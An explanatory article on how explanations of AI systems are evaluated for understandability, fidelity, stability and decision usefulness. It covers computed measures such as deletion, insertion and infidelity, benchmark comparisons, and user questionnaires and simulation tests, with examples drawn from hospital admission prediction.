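# Evaluating explanations of AI systems for understandability, trustworthiness and usefulness in decisions

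## What is being judged when an explanation is evaluated

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to give people usable information about why a system produced a particular output, or about how it produces outputs in general. People need this information because most modern AI systems learn from data instead of following rules that someone wrote down, and what they learn is stored as numbers that even their developers cannot read directly. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single output, from global ones, which concern the model as a whole. Many methods now exist for producing both kinds. Judging the results has proved harder, partly because a "good" explanation can mean several different things.

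### One patient, several explanations

Emergency departments are often crowded, and an early forecast of who will need a bed helps staff prepare. Brown, Marostica and colleagues (2026), in *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, trained models to make this forecast on 620,729 visits to three Mayo Clinic emergency departments in the United States. Their best model takes 23 facts available at triage (the first assessment on arrival), such as age, vital signs and mode of arrival. It outputs a probability of admission and flags the patient if the probability is above 0.5. For one 79-year-old with shortness of breath and a blood oxygen saturation of 89%, the probability was 0.85.

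A doctor who sees that flag may want to know the reason for it. Brown and colleagues supplied a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. They used SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the input features using a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. For this patient, the low oxygen reading, age, presenting complaint and diastolic blood pressure of 66 stood out. When the input is an image, such as an X-ray, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over it.

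The doctor could also get a counterfactual explanation, which names a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would not have flagged this patient if their oxygen saturation had been 96% and everything else had been the same. A rule gives conditions, such as "if saturation is below 92% and age is above 75, admit". (The numbers in both examples are invented.) In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) tried out AraucanaXAI, among other tools, on Italian clinicians. AraucanaXAI produces rules of this sort by growing a small decision tree around the patient. An explanation by example would show earlier patients who resembled this one and what happened to them.

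Finally, the system could give its reasons in a few sentences of ordinary prose. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that a text generator trained on explanations written by people learns to produce convincing text, with no guarantee that the text reflects what the model did.

### Why there is no answer key

Checking the model's accuracy is straightforward because hospital records show which patients were admitted, but no hospital records the correct attribution for a patient. Dave, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Hospital Admission at Emergency Department Triage*, built a similar model from 526,145 visits to two Montreal hospitals and tested it on a fifth of them. The model gave a randomly picked admitted patient a higher probability of admission than a randomly picked discharged patient 86% of the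 time.

Without such a record, disagreements are hard to settle. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used four attribution methods to explain the same positive prediction from a neural network that predicts diabetes. The four explanations conflicted. In the SHAP explanation, the patient's body mass index pushed the prediction away from diabetes, while in the Integrated Gradients explanation it pushed the prediction towards diabetes.

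"The right explanation" is ambiguous. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that are responsible for the outcome in the world from the features that influence the model's output. Most evaluation of explanations concerns the model, including any flawed patterns it has learned. The obvious test is to remove a feature and measure how much the output changes. Since a feature such as a patient's oxygen saturation can't simply be removed, the tester has to replace it with another value, and the altered record may describe a patient unlike any in the model's training data. Some researchers therefore build artificial datasets in which they can change features without this problem.

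The Montreal study shows how easy it is to confuse the two senses. Its SHAP chart suggested that people with very many emergency visits in the past year were *less* likely to be admitted. This surprised the researchers, so they checked the admission records. Admission rates rose across the range of zero to five earlier visits (from 14% to 28% among patients at the middle level of urgency) and fell only among the small group with 12 or more. This sensible check makes the attribution easier to believe, but it only confirms a pattern in the hospital's data. It doesn't establish whether the model relied on that pattern as heavily as the chart implied.

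### Understandable, trustworthy, useful

Evaluators look for three qualities. Understandability is how well the intended user can grasp the explanation and, through it, the system's behaviour. Trustworthiness is whether the explanation deserves to be believed, regardless of whether people do believe it. It depends mainly on fidelity (often called "faithfulness"), which is how accurately the explanation reflects what drove the model's output, and on stability, which is whether similar inputs with similar outputs receive similar explanations. Decision usefulness is how much the explanation improves people's decisions compared with the same AI output without it.

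An explanation can fail on any one of understandability, trustworthiness and usefulness while meeting the other two. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of AI explanations with cardiovascular staff, one clinician told the interviewers, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." A brief explanation cleared up the confusion, but a busy triage desk may have nobody to give one. A SHAP chart could still be accurate there, and even somewhat useful. When the bars for and against admission nearly cancel out, the patient is a borderline case, and a nurse could learn to look twice at such charts without knowing what the bars measure.

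Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose explanations are clear and useful but false. It highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users do better with this system because the punctuation highlights make them suspicious, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. No real system could separate its correct and incorrect outputs so perfectly, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any correlation between sensible-looking explanations and correct outputs will produce some of the same benefit. Better decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation accurately reflects how the model works.

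An explanation can also fail to be useful because it repeats what the user already knows. The attribution for the 79-year-old may be perfectly clear and accurate, but a doctor hardly needs it to notice a breathless elderly patient with low oxygen. This may be quite common, since *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) summarizes earlier experiments as offering little evidence that explanations improve decisions.

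An explanation's usefulness also depends on whose decision it informs. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One system learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A doctor who followed the rule would have sent home people in serious danger. The same rule was useful to the developers because it exposed a flaw they could remove. It also persuaded them not to try their more accurate neural networks on patients, because those had surely learned the asthma pattern too, and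 perhaps others that nobody could see.

Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) generalise the point in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*. Engineers want explanations that help them debug, while doctors want relevant factors, comparisons with similar patients and a way to ask "what if" questions. Patients need help weighing their own risks, and regulators need a record that lets them assign responsibility. An explanation that serves one group well can be useless to the others.

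### Fidelity and plausibility

The asthma rule described the model accurately but would seem absurd to any doctor, so it had high fidelity and low plausibility. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what domain experts believe about the task, regardless of what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg say that researchers often confuse the two, and they think this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning, and the defendant is worse off the more convincing that explanation is.

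They also argue that people cannot judge fidelity by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one. So when experts approve of an explanation, they are mostly reporting that it seems plausible. One clinician in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* was pleased to find a particular blood marker at the top of the chart because the clinician would have guessed the same. This reaction is useful to know about, but it is not evidence about the model.

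Evaluators can also mistake a fault in the model for a fault in the explanation. Gilpin and colleagues describe a heatmap on cancer images that highlighted the name of the hospital printed on the scan. The heatmap accurately showed what a terrible model was relying on, so an evaluator who marked it down because it looked wrong would be penalising the method for finding the model's fault.

### The explanation, the reader and the decision

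An evaluator also has to choose what to measure. *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Speith and Langer, 2023) describes a chain in which a method provides information, the information helps someone understand the system, and that understanding affects a further outcome, such as the accuracy of diagnoses. A test can examine the information, the person's understanding of the system, or the final outcome.

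Success at one point in the chain does not guarantee success at the next. Readers may not understand accurate information, and people who report that they understand a system sometimes answer questions about it wrongly. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) divides understanding into interpreting the explanation correctly and interpreting the model's behaviour correctly. A nurse might read every bar on a chart correctly and still not know what the model would do with the next patient. Evaluators who measure only the final result learn little about why an explanation failed.

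The study by Bergomi and colleagues assessed both the fidelity of explanations and clinicians' opinions of them. Ten clinicians each reviewed ten real COVID-19 patients, for whom models had predicted either hospital or home care. With each case they saw SHAP attributions, AraucanaXAI rules and a third explanation from a Bayesian network, a type of model that people can inspect directly. To check fidelity, the researchers compared the output implied by each explanation with the model's own. SHAP agreed in 50 cases out of 50 and AraucanaXAI in 48. SHAP's result is weaker evidence of fidelity than it seems, because its scores add up to the model's output by design, whether or not the individual scores are right. The clinicians then rated how intuitive each explanation was and how far it helped them decide, and SHAP was the favourite.

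The model had got half of the cases wrong, yet the clinicians accepted its predictions 86% of the time on average. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted about seven in ten of the wrong ones. It would be unfair to blame the explanations for this, since nobody saw the predictions without them, and the correct cases always came first, which may have built up confidence. But high ratings for clarity and helpfulness did not mean that the clinicians were catching errors.

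### Three levels of testing

The standard classification, from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), sorts these tests by how closely they resemble real use.

| Level | Who takes part | How it might look for the admission model | Cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Software alters the top-ranked inputs and records how far the probability moves | Lowest | The score may mean nothing to any user |
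| Human-grounded | Often lay people, on a simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and predict whether the model will flag the patient | Moderate | Volunteers are not emergency doctors |
| Application-grounded | Domain experts, on the real task or part of it | Emergency doctors decide on admissions with and without the explanation | Highest | Experts are scarce, and each result belongs to one setting |

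At the middle level, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest asking people to pick the better of two explanations, to predict the model's output (forward simulation), or to say what would have to change for the output to change. These tasks let researchers recruit more participants for less money and control conditions such as time pressure, but they are less realistic. Clinicians, for example, group facts in ways that lay people do not, and may prefer a more elaborate explanation that confirms what they already know. For tests with experts on the real task, Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans help other people do the same job.

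They consider computed scores, the least demanding level of evaluation, most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the score tracks something people need. Researchers have often skipped that step. Rawal and colleagues cite a review of roughly 300 papers that proposed new explanation methods. One in seven included a user study, and one in three relied entirely on anecdotes. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no usability test, and they describe any gain in clinicians' trust as a hypothesis.

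### Engineering measures and expert criteria

Most engineering measures belong to that cheapest level. They are computed measures, meaning that software calculates a score from the model and the explanation, without human participants. An expert criterion is a requirement that domain experts set or judge, such as clinical relevance. Expert criteria can reveal faults that computed measures miss, and vice versa.

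SHAP scores can be unstable when two inputs are closely related. Brown and colleagues warn that credit may shift from one input to the other between patients, or after engineers retrain the model. A doctor who looks at one chart at a time cannot notice this, but a stability score computed over thousands of patients can reveal it. However, a participant in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* wanted the normal range printed beside each reading, and no calculation on the model would have revealed that. *Explanations are a Means to an End* gives a more basic reason for using both calculations and user feedback: fidelity is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve human understanding.

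In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical AI, a method must pass computed tests of stability, agreement with experts' annotations and fidelity, in that order, before medical experts judge whether its explanations are useful for a clinical task. This saves the experts from spending time on many poor explanations. But agreement with experts' annotations is a test of plausibility. Applied to single explanations, it would have rejected the asthma rule before any doctor saw it.

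## Computed tests of whether an explanation is true of the model

To compute a fidelity score, a tester usually changes the input, or less often the model, and checks whether the result fits the explanation. Researchers designed most of these tests for feature attributions. In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's output for an input x, such as the probability of admission, and φ is the list of attribution scores.

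### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the one that has the highest attribution, and records the model's output after each step. If the explanation has picked out what the model relied on, the output should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from an empty input and adds features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes both as widely used for heatmaps, where the features are pixels. The score is the area under the curve, which amounts to an average:

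deletion score = [f(x₀) + f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)] ÷ (n + 1)

Here n is the number of features and xₖ is the input without its k highest-ranked features. A low deletion score is good. The insertion score is the same average taken over inputs that contain only the k highest-ranked features, and a high score is good.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, built a toy model to compare other measures, but it is small enough to run a deletion test by hand. Call its four features A, B, C and D. With all four present the output is 20, and it falls as features go missing:

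| Features present | ABCD | BCD | ACD | ABD | ABC | AB | AD | BC | CD | One or none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 20 | 8 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

Suppose an explanation gives A a score of 12, B 3, C 2 and D 1. Removing A takes the output from 20 to 8, removing B takes it to 6, and removing C takes it to 0, where it stays. The deletion score is (20 + 8 + 6 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 6.8. A second explanation gives the same features scores of 2, 4, 3 and 1, so B is removed first, then C, A and D. The outputs are 20, 17, 5, 0 and 0, which average 8.4. The first explanation does better because its deletion score is lower.

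The second explanation scores better on the insertion test, 9.2 to 8.0, because the features depend on each other. Removing A greatly reduces the output when the other three are present, but A and B alone produce an output of only 1, while B and C alone produce 7.

A deletion score means little without a comparison. *M4*, a benchmark for attribution methods (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), tested a standard image classifier and included random heatmaps as a control. Removing pixels in random order lowered the output by 0.599 on average. Removing them in the order given by GradCAM, a popular heatmap method, lowered it by 0.628, only slightly more, presumably because removing pixels from all over an image damages it whatever the order. A better test is to also remove the *least* important pixels first and measure the gap between the two output curves. The gap was 0.008 for the random heatmap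 and 0.424 for GradCAM.

Removal tests can also mislead when two inputs carry the same information, because removing one may leave the output unchanged even though the model uses both. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of computed measures.

### What to put in place of a missing feature

These tests must replace each value they remove with another one. Setting a patient's oxygen saturation to zero would describe an impossible patient, and using the hospital average would describe a realistic patient who breathes well. Testers of image models use black or grey pixels, random noise, blurring and other substitutes.

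The choice of replacement value can decide which attribution method scores best in the deletion test. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) varied this value while testing over 15 methods on an image classifier, using more than 2,000 images. The ranking changed so much that a researcher could pick a value to favour a particular method.

They also proved that this happens even with a simple linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose feature P has a weight of 3 and a value of 1, and feature Q has a weight of 1 and a value of 5. Setting P to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting Q to zero lowers it by 5, so an explanation should rank Q first. If the tester instead adds random noise to a feature, the output changes by three times the noise for P but only by the noise itself for Q, so P should rank first. Methods that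 multiply weight by value are optimal under the first test, and methods that report the weight alone are optimal under the second.

Insertion rankings looked steadier across 11 replacement values, but insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and 80% of the score came from images far from the model's training data. An image with no information should not produce a confident prediction, but with most replacement values it did. Picard and colleagues found that, among existing replacement values, those that erased more information also made the image less like the training data. They propose computing a replacement image for each model that leaves its second-to-last layer inactive, which improves this trade-off.

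Another remedy is to remove the top-ranked features from the training data and retrain the model, so that the altered inputs resemble the data it was trained on. But as Dembinsky and colleagues point out, retraining can change the model in uncontrolled ways, and the explanation was of the original model.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Some explanations select a set of features without ranking them, such as the words in a review that made a model call it positive. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two measures for these in 2020. If R is the selected set,

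comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should make the output drop sharply. Sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should be enough to support the output. To apply these measures to an attribution, testers usually take its few highest-ranked features as R.

Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues (2019), uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order:

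infidelity = average of [φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Here, I is a random change to the input, φ·I is the drop in output that the attributions predict, and the term after it is the actual drop. Infidelity is therefore the average squared error of the explanation's predictions, and lower is better.

The next table applies all five measures to the toy model and adds a third explanation. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use each explanation's top two features, and infidelity removes one feature at a time. The last three columns come from Shanklin and colleagues, and the deletion and insertion scores can be calculated from the outputs above.

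| Attributions (A, B, C, D) | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **6.8** | 8.0 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 8.4 | **9.2** | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on at least one measure, even though the arithmetic is correct and there is no random noise. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures test different claims. An attribution might mean that removing A alone would lower the output by 12 points, that the output depends on A and B together, or that A and B are enough to produce it. In this model the first claim is true and the last is badly wrong. Since it is unclear from the explanation which claim is meant, they think evaluators should choose a measure based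 on how people will use the explanation. A doctor who suspects a faulty oxygen sensor wants to know how much that one reading contributed. An auditor checking whether the stated reasons could support a decision by themselves is asking something closer to the third claim.

### Randomising the model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 to replace them with random numbers and produce the explanation again. If φ is the original explanation and φ′ is the one from the scrambled model, the check is

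similarity(φ, φ′), which should be low

Picard and colleagues describe the original procedure as progressively scrambling a model's weights, with a companion test on a model trained with random labels. An explanation that barely changes under these tests cannot depend much on what the model learned. The procedure exposed some methods whose heatmaps depended only on the image. Such a heatmap can look convincing because the outline of a dog, for example, is in the picture even if the model has not learned to recognize dogs.

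Li and colleagues regard the check as an easy way to filter out bad methods. Passing it proves little, since a program that printed new random scores each time would produce two unrelated explanations and pass.

### Models whose rules are known

Researchers can also build a model whose correct explanation they know. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models that add up separate terms:

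F(x) = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₘ

Each term C depends on one feature or a few, so its true contribution can be read directly from the model. The error is the distance between the true contributions and those in the explanation. When a term combines two features, such as age and oxygen saturation, there is no single correct way to divide its contribution between them, so the term is compared with the sum of the two attributions.

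One study tested five explanation methods on 2,000 artificial models and then on models trained on real data. SHAP did best, often by a wide margin. On one house-price model, its error was 0.001, on a scale where 0 means the contributions have the right proportions. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, had an error of 0.709. All five methods got worse as the models gained more features and more interactions between them.

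This test avoids the problem of strange inputs because it scores the explanation without removing anything. Its weakness is that it uses simpler models than the ones people need explained. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that a method that fails on these models should not be expected to do well on a typical neural network, which contains more interactions. That is reasonable, but success on a simple model doesn't show that the method will work on a complicated one. The test also somewhat favors SHAP, which assumes that contributions add up.

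Researchers can also plant known answers in images. Li and colleagues painted patches on training images and reversed those images' labels, so a model could predict correctly only by using the patch. Three attribution methods found the patch almost perfectly, scoring between 0.998 and 1.000, while random heatmaps scored about 0.08. The test can distinguish useless methods from good ones, but it is too easy to show which of the good methods is best.

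### Stability

The simplest stability measure is max-sensitivity:

max-sensitivity = the largest ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ for any x′ within distance r of x

The double bars mean distance, so this is the most the explanation can change when the input changes slightly. Suppose a patient's oxygen saturation goes from 89% to 90% and the probability of admission hardly changes, but the attribution for oxygen falls from 0.20 to 0.05. A nurse who saw both charts would have good reason to distrust them.

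Local stability divides by the size of the input change:

local stability = the largest ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ÷ ‖x′ − x‖ for any x′ within distance r of x

Despite the name, a low value is better. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes two common adjustments. Relative stability uses percentage changes, so that evaluators can compare methods whose scores have different ranges. Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with an average, so that one unusual input does not determine the result.

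An explanation that is the same for every patient is useless, but it is perfectly stable, so a stability score alone would rank it first. In the M4 tests, a constant heatmap scored 0.000 on the gap between the deletion curves. A strict stability requirement would also rule out some accurate explanations, which may need to change when a small change in the input really does change the model's output. Subhash and colleagues therefore recommend making explanations as stable as possible subject to a minimum level of fidelity. Stability and fidelity don't always conflict, and averaging the explanations of several nearby inputs can improve both.

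Some researchers trust stability scores more than fidelity scores. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), which concerns health applications, examined ten computed measures and found that none gave perfect results. Only an estimate of local stability passed both of the paper's robustness tests. The framework uses this estimate as its main stability criterion and leaves out fidelity scores because nobody has been able to verify them. This is a serious drawback, since a system could pass this stage with explanations that are stable but false.

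### Sparsity

A sparse explanation concentrates on a few features. One common measure is entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Each p is one feature's share of the total attribution, ignoring minus signs. Entropy is 0 when one feature has the entire share, and its maximum with four features is 2, when their shares are equal. In the toy example, the explanation 12, 3, 2, 1 has an entropy of 1.4, and the other two have 1.8.

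Sparsity measures how easy an explanation is to take in, not whether it is true. An explanation that named only one irrelevant feature would be as sparse as possible. Entropy is also a flawed measure of readability when the features are pixels, because it ignores where they are. A heatmap with one solid patch over a tumour can score worse than one with scattered dots. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, found this pattern in all three sparsity measures they used. They recommend developing new measures or returning to user studies.

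### How far the measures agree

That finding comes from LATEC, the largest such comparison for vision models. Klein and colleagues applied 17 attribution methods to images (photographs and medical images), 3D scans and point clouds (sets of points that outline a solid object), using three datasets and three model designs for each type of input. They scored the heatmaps with 20 measures, of which 11 concerned fidelity, six stability and three sparsity. This produced 7,560 combinations and 378,000 scores. Because the raw scores have no common scale, the researchers compared each method's rank under each measure.

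Measures of the same quality often ranked methods differently. On images, one method designed for transformers came first out of 17 on three fidelity measures and last on a fourth. Integrated Gradients came first on max-sensitivity and local stability, but 11th or 12th on three versions of relative stability. A researcher who reported only one or two measures could have made either method look excellent or poor.

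Klein and colleagues also tested whether the measures agreed on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. For four of the methods, including DeepLIFT and Occlusion, they did in only about 27% of cases on images. For Kernel SHAP they did in a large majority of cases, though the fidelity measures mostly ranked it low. The sparsity measures agreed almost perfectly and shared the flaw described above, so agreement doesn't prove that measures are right.

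Expected Gradients, a relative of SHAP, was the best method overall and ranked near the top for both fidelity and stability, but it came last on all three sparsity measures for images. Rankings usually carried over from one dataset or model design to another, but they changed a lot between types of input.

The M4 benchmark reports correlations among its five fidelity measures, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none. One measure scores an explanation by its similarity to the average explanation from several other models. It correlated fairly well with the gap between the deletion curves (0.58) and with infidelity (−0.59, where the minus sign means agreement because low infidelity is good), but had no correlation with the plain deletion score. The plain deletion score and the gap had a correlation of only 0.29, even though they share half their data. Similarity to other models'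 explanations is a questionable standard, since it would penalise an accurate explanation of a model that had learned something unusual.

Newer comparisons are somewhat more encouraging. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods with 17 measures on models that read documents such as forms. They found moderate to strong agreement among several of the fidelity measures, but judged the infidelity measure unreliable. In M4, infidelity had agreed reasonably well with two other measures. The results may differ because M4 masked random parts of the input, while DocXEval added noise. Occlusion was the most faithful method on documents, but had ranked in the middle on LATEC's images.

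*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns each explanation into a small predictor and tests how well it reproduces the model's output on new data. When the test was used to compare methods for a particular model and dataset, its results had a correlation of 0.45 with faithfulness correlation, an older measure that removes random groups of features and checks whether the drops in output match the groups' total attributions. This suggests that the two measure something related but would still often lead to different choices of method.

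Test settings cause some of the disagreement. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compared eight methods on six model designs and found that different settings could produce different rankings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts an earlier study by Tomsett and colleagues in which some measures depended heavily on settings that their inventors had not documented. It concludes that evaluators should use several measures and report where they disagree. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes that anyone publishing a measure fill in a standard form listing its assumptions, its known failures and how a method could score highly without being better.

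*Learn to Rank*, for example, trains a system to produce heatmaps that do well on deletion and insertion. Dembinsky and colleagues see a similar problem with explanation methods that build a quality measure into their design, because a score may no longer be a reliable test of a method that optimises for it. Deletion and insertion results for a system like the one in *Learn to Rank* therefore need support from a measure that was not used in its training.

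### Which explanations have measures

Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 1,459 papers and found 362 that proposed a computed measure or a variant of one. They sorted the measures into 41 groups by similarity. Fidelity has the most groups, with 18 that address it directly and three that do so partly. Plausibility has 12. Only two groups test whether a method gives the same explanation when run again, and only one measures how much computing an explanation takes. Having many measures is not necessarily a good sign, because the reviewers found no accepted way to quantify fidelity. Few measures come with a threshold for a good score, so the reviewers suggest comparing results with those of random explanations, as M4 did.

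The measures are also unevenly spread across kinds of explanation:

| Kind of explanation | Groups of measures with published use | Including those the reviewers consider adaptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature attributions | 25 | 25 |
| Examples, including counterfactuals | 15 | 25 |
| Simple models that imitate the original | 11 | 21 |
| Concepts, such as "striped" or "has wheels" | 6 | 22 |
| Ordinary prose | 2 | 17 |

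Every kind of explanation has some measures, and every kind has at least one for every property if we include those the reviewers called adaptable, meaning only that they thought the measures could work. For prose, they found published uses of only two groups of measures, and none designed for it. They exclude text that only restates an attribution chart in words, because an evaluator can test the chart instead, which isn't possible with prose that a language model writes for itself.

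## Measuring whether people understand an explanation

An explanation can score well on every computed measure and still confuse the people who use it, such as nurses. To find out whether they understand it, evaluators have to ask them questions based on what they need to understand.

### The explanation, the output and the model

A nurse looking at the SHAP chart for the 79-year-old patient might understand the chart, why the model flagged this patient, or how the model assesses patients in general. The table gives an invented test item for each.

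| What the nurse may understand | Test item | How to mark the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The explanation | Does this chart show that the model would not have flagged the patient at a saturation of 96%? | The right answer is no, because the chart only scores the readings the patient had |
| This output | If saturation had been 96% and everything else the same, would the model have flagged the patient? | Run the model on the altered record |
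| The model in general | Here is a new patient, aged 52, with chest pain. Will the model flag them? | Run the model on the new record |

*Explanation Navigator* (2026), summarising earlier studies, notes that readers often interpret explanations differently from how they were meant. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 people on four kinds of explanation. They explained only simple models whose workings are fully visible, so the explanations were certain to be accurate. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it conveyed and another about something it left open. A counterfactual, for example, leaves open how important the changed feature is to the model.

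Participants found feature importance charts easier to understand than counterfactuals, but they also drew more unsupported conclusions from the charts. People who made this mistake were more confident than those who noticed that the information was missing. A test that asked only about what was in the explanations would have favoured the explanations that people over-interpreted most.

### Questionnaires

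The easiest method is to ask people whether they understand. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) created the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, defining satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand. The scale has eight statements, such as "From the explanation, I understand how the [tool] works" and "This explanation of how the [tool] works has sufficient detail." Users rate each from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), for a total of 8 to 40.

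The evidence for the scale is thin. Answers to the items were consistent with one another (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), but this doesn't establish that they measure understanding. To test whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones, Hoffman and colleagues asked eight volunteers to rate explanations of things like cruise control. Experts wrote the good versions, and the researchers wrote bad ones that were sparse and partly wrong. The good versions averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large gap that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Eight items rated from 1 to 5 can total at most 40, so the volunteers can't have rated the published eight items on that range.

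Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, adapted a popular software usability questionnaire into the System Causability Scale. "Causability" is their term for how well an explanation gives its user a causal understanding. The ten statements include "I understood the explanations within the context of my work" and "I could change the level of detail on demand." Users again rate each from 1 to 5, and

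score = sum of the ten ratings ÷ 50

In one example, a doctor's ratings of a well-known heart disease risk calculator added up to 43, for a score of 0.86. That is less impressive than it looks, because the lowest possible score is 0.20 and answering "neutral" throughout gives 0.60.

The total also mixes understanding with other qualities, such as how promptly the explanation arrived. Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the steps between ratings may not be equal, which makes adding them up questionable. All ten statements are favourable, so a user who agrees with everything will give a high score. The original usability questionnaire alternated favourable and unfavourable statements.

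Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, asked 15 experts which items were necessary for an Italian version. They dropped the statement that most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly, because only about half the experts considered it necessary. Dropping it seems right, since users can only guess how quickly other people would learn. The researchers did not test whether people give the same answers when asked again later.

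Both scales measure how much people feel they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised users' perceived understanding and their perceived trust. The more someone's perceived understanding rose, the more their trust tended to rise, which is a problem if they are wrong about how much they understand.

### Tests of performance

Performance tests make people use what they have understood. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output, and in counterfactual simulation, they reason about a changed input. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) asks users to change an attribute themselves to change the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, make the change for users and ask what the model will do. This version is easier to run on a large scale and probably easier for users, who don't have to work out which change would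 matter.

Another test is to have people find the model's errors. The inventors of LIME asked participants to work out why a classifier was failing, and *Conversational Explanations* (2025) asked them to pick the most accurate of three classifiers. An emergency doctor might spot a mistaken flag from medical knowledge alone, so these tests need a comparison group that sees no explanations.

Evaluators can also ask people to describe the model's rule in their own words. Hoffman and colleagues suggest breaking an expert's description into its component claims and counting how many appear in the user's. Their expert description of cruise control contains six claims, including that the control unit calculates the car's speed, so a user who mentions three would score 50%. This method shows in detail what someone has misunderstood, but marking is slow and articulate people have an advantage. It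 also requires a correct description to mark against, which may not exist for a large neural network.

### What affects a forward simulation score

Suppose a volunteer correctly predicts the admission model's output for 70% of patients. If the model flags 30 patients in every 100, the volunteer could have done this by answering "not flagged" every time. A simple correction is

corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

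where chance is the score that someone could get without knowing anything about the individual patients. Here the corrected score is 0.

Knowledge of the subject can also inflate the score. Hase and Bansal used a model that predicts from personal records whether someone earns over $50,000, and it was right 83% of the time. Someone who always knew the true answer would therefore predict the model's output correctly 83% of the time without understanding the model. To prevent this, they chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them. Expertise can also lower the score. Doctors would expect the pneumonia model described earlier to treat asthma as a danger, so they would predict its output wrongly.

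The explanation itself may give away the answer. LIME's explanations, for example, include the predicted output. Hase and Bansal therefore kept the explained examples separate from the test inputs. Their forward test had four steps:

1. Users studied 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
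3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They repeated the predictions from step 2.

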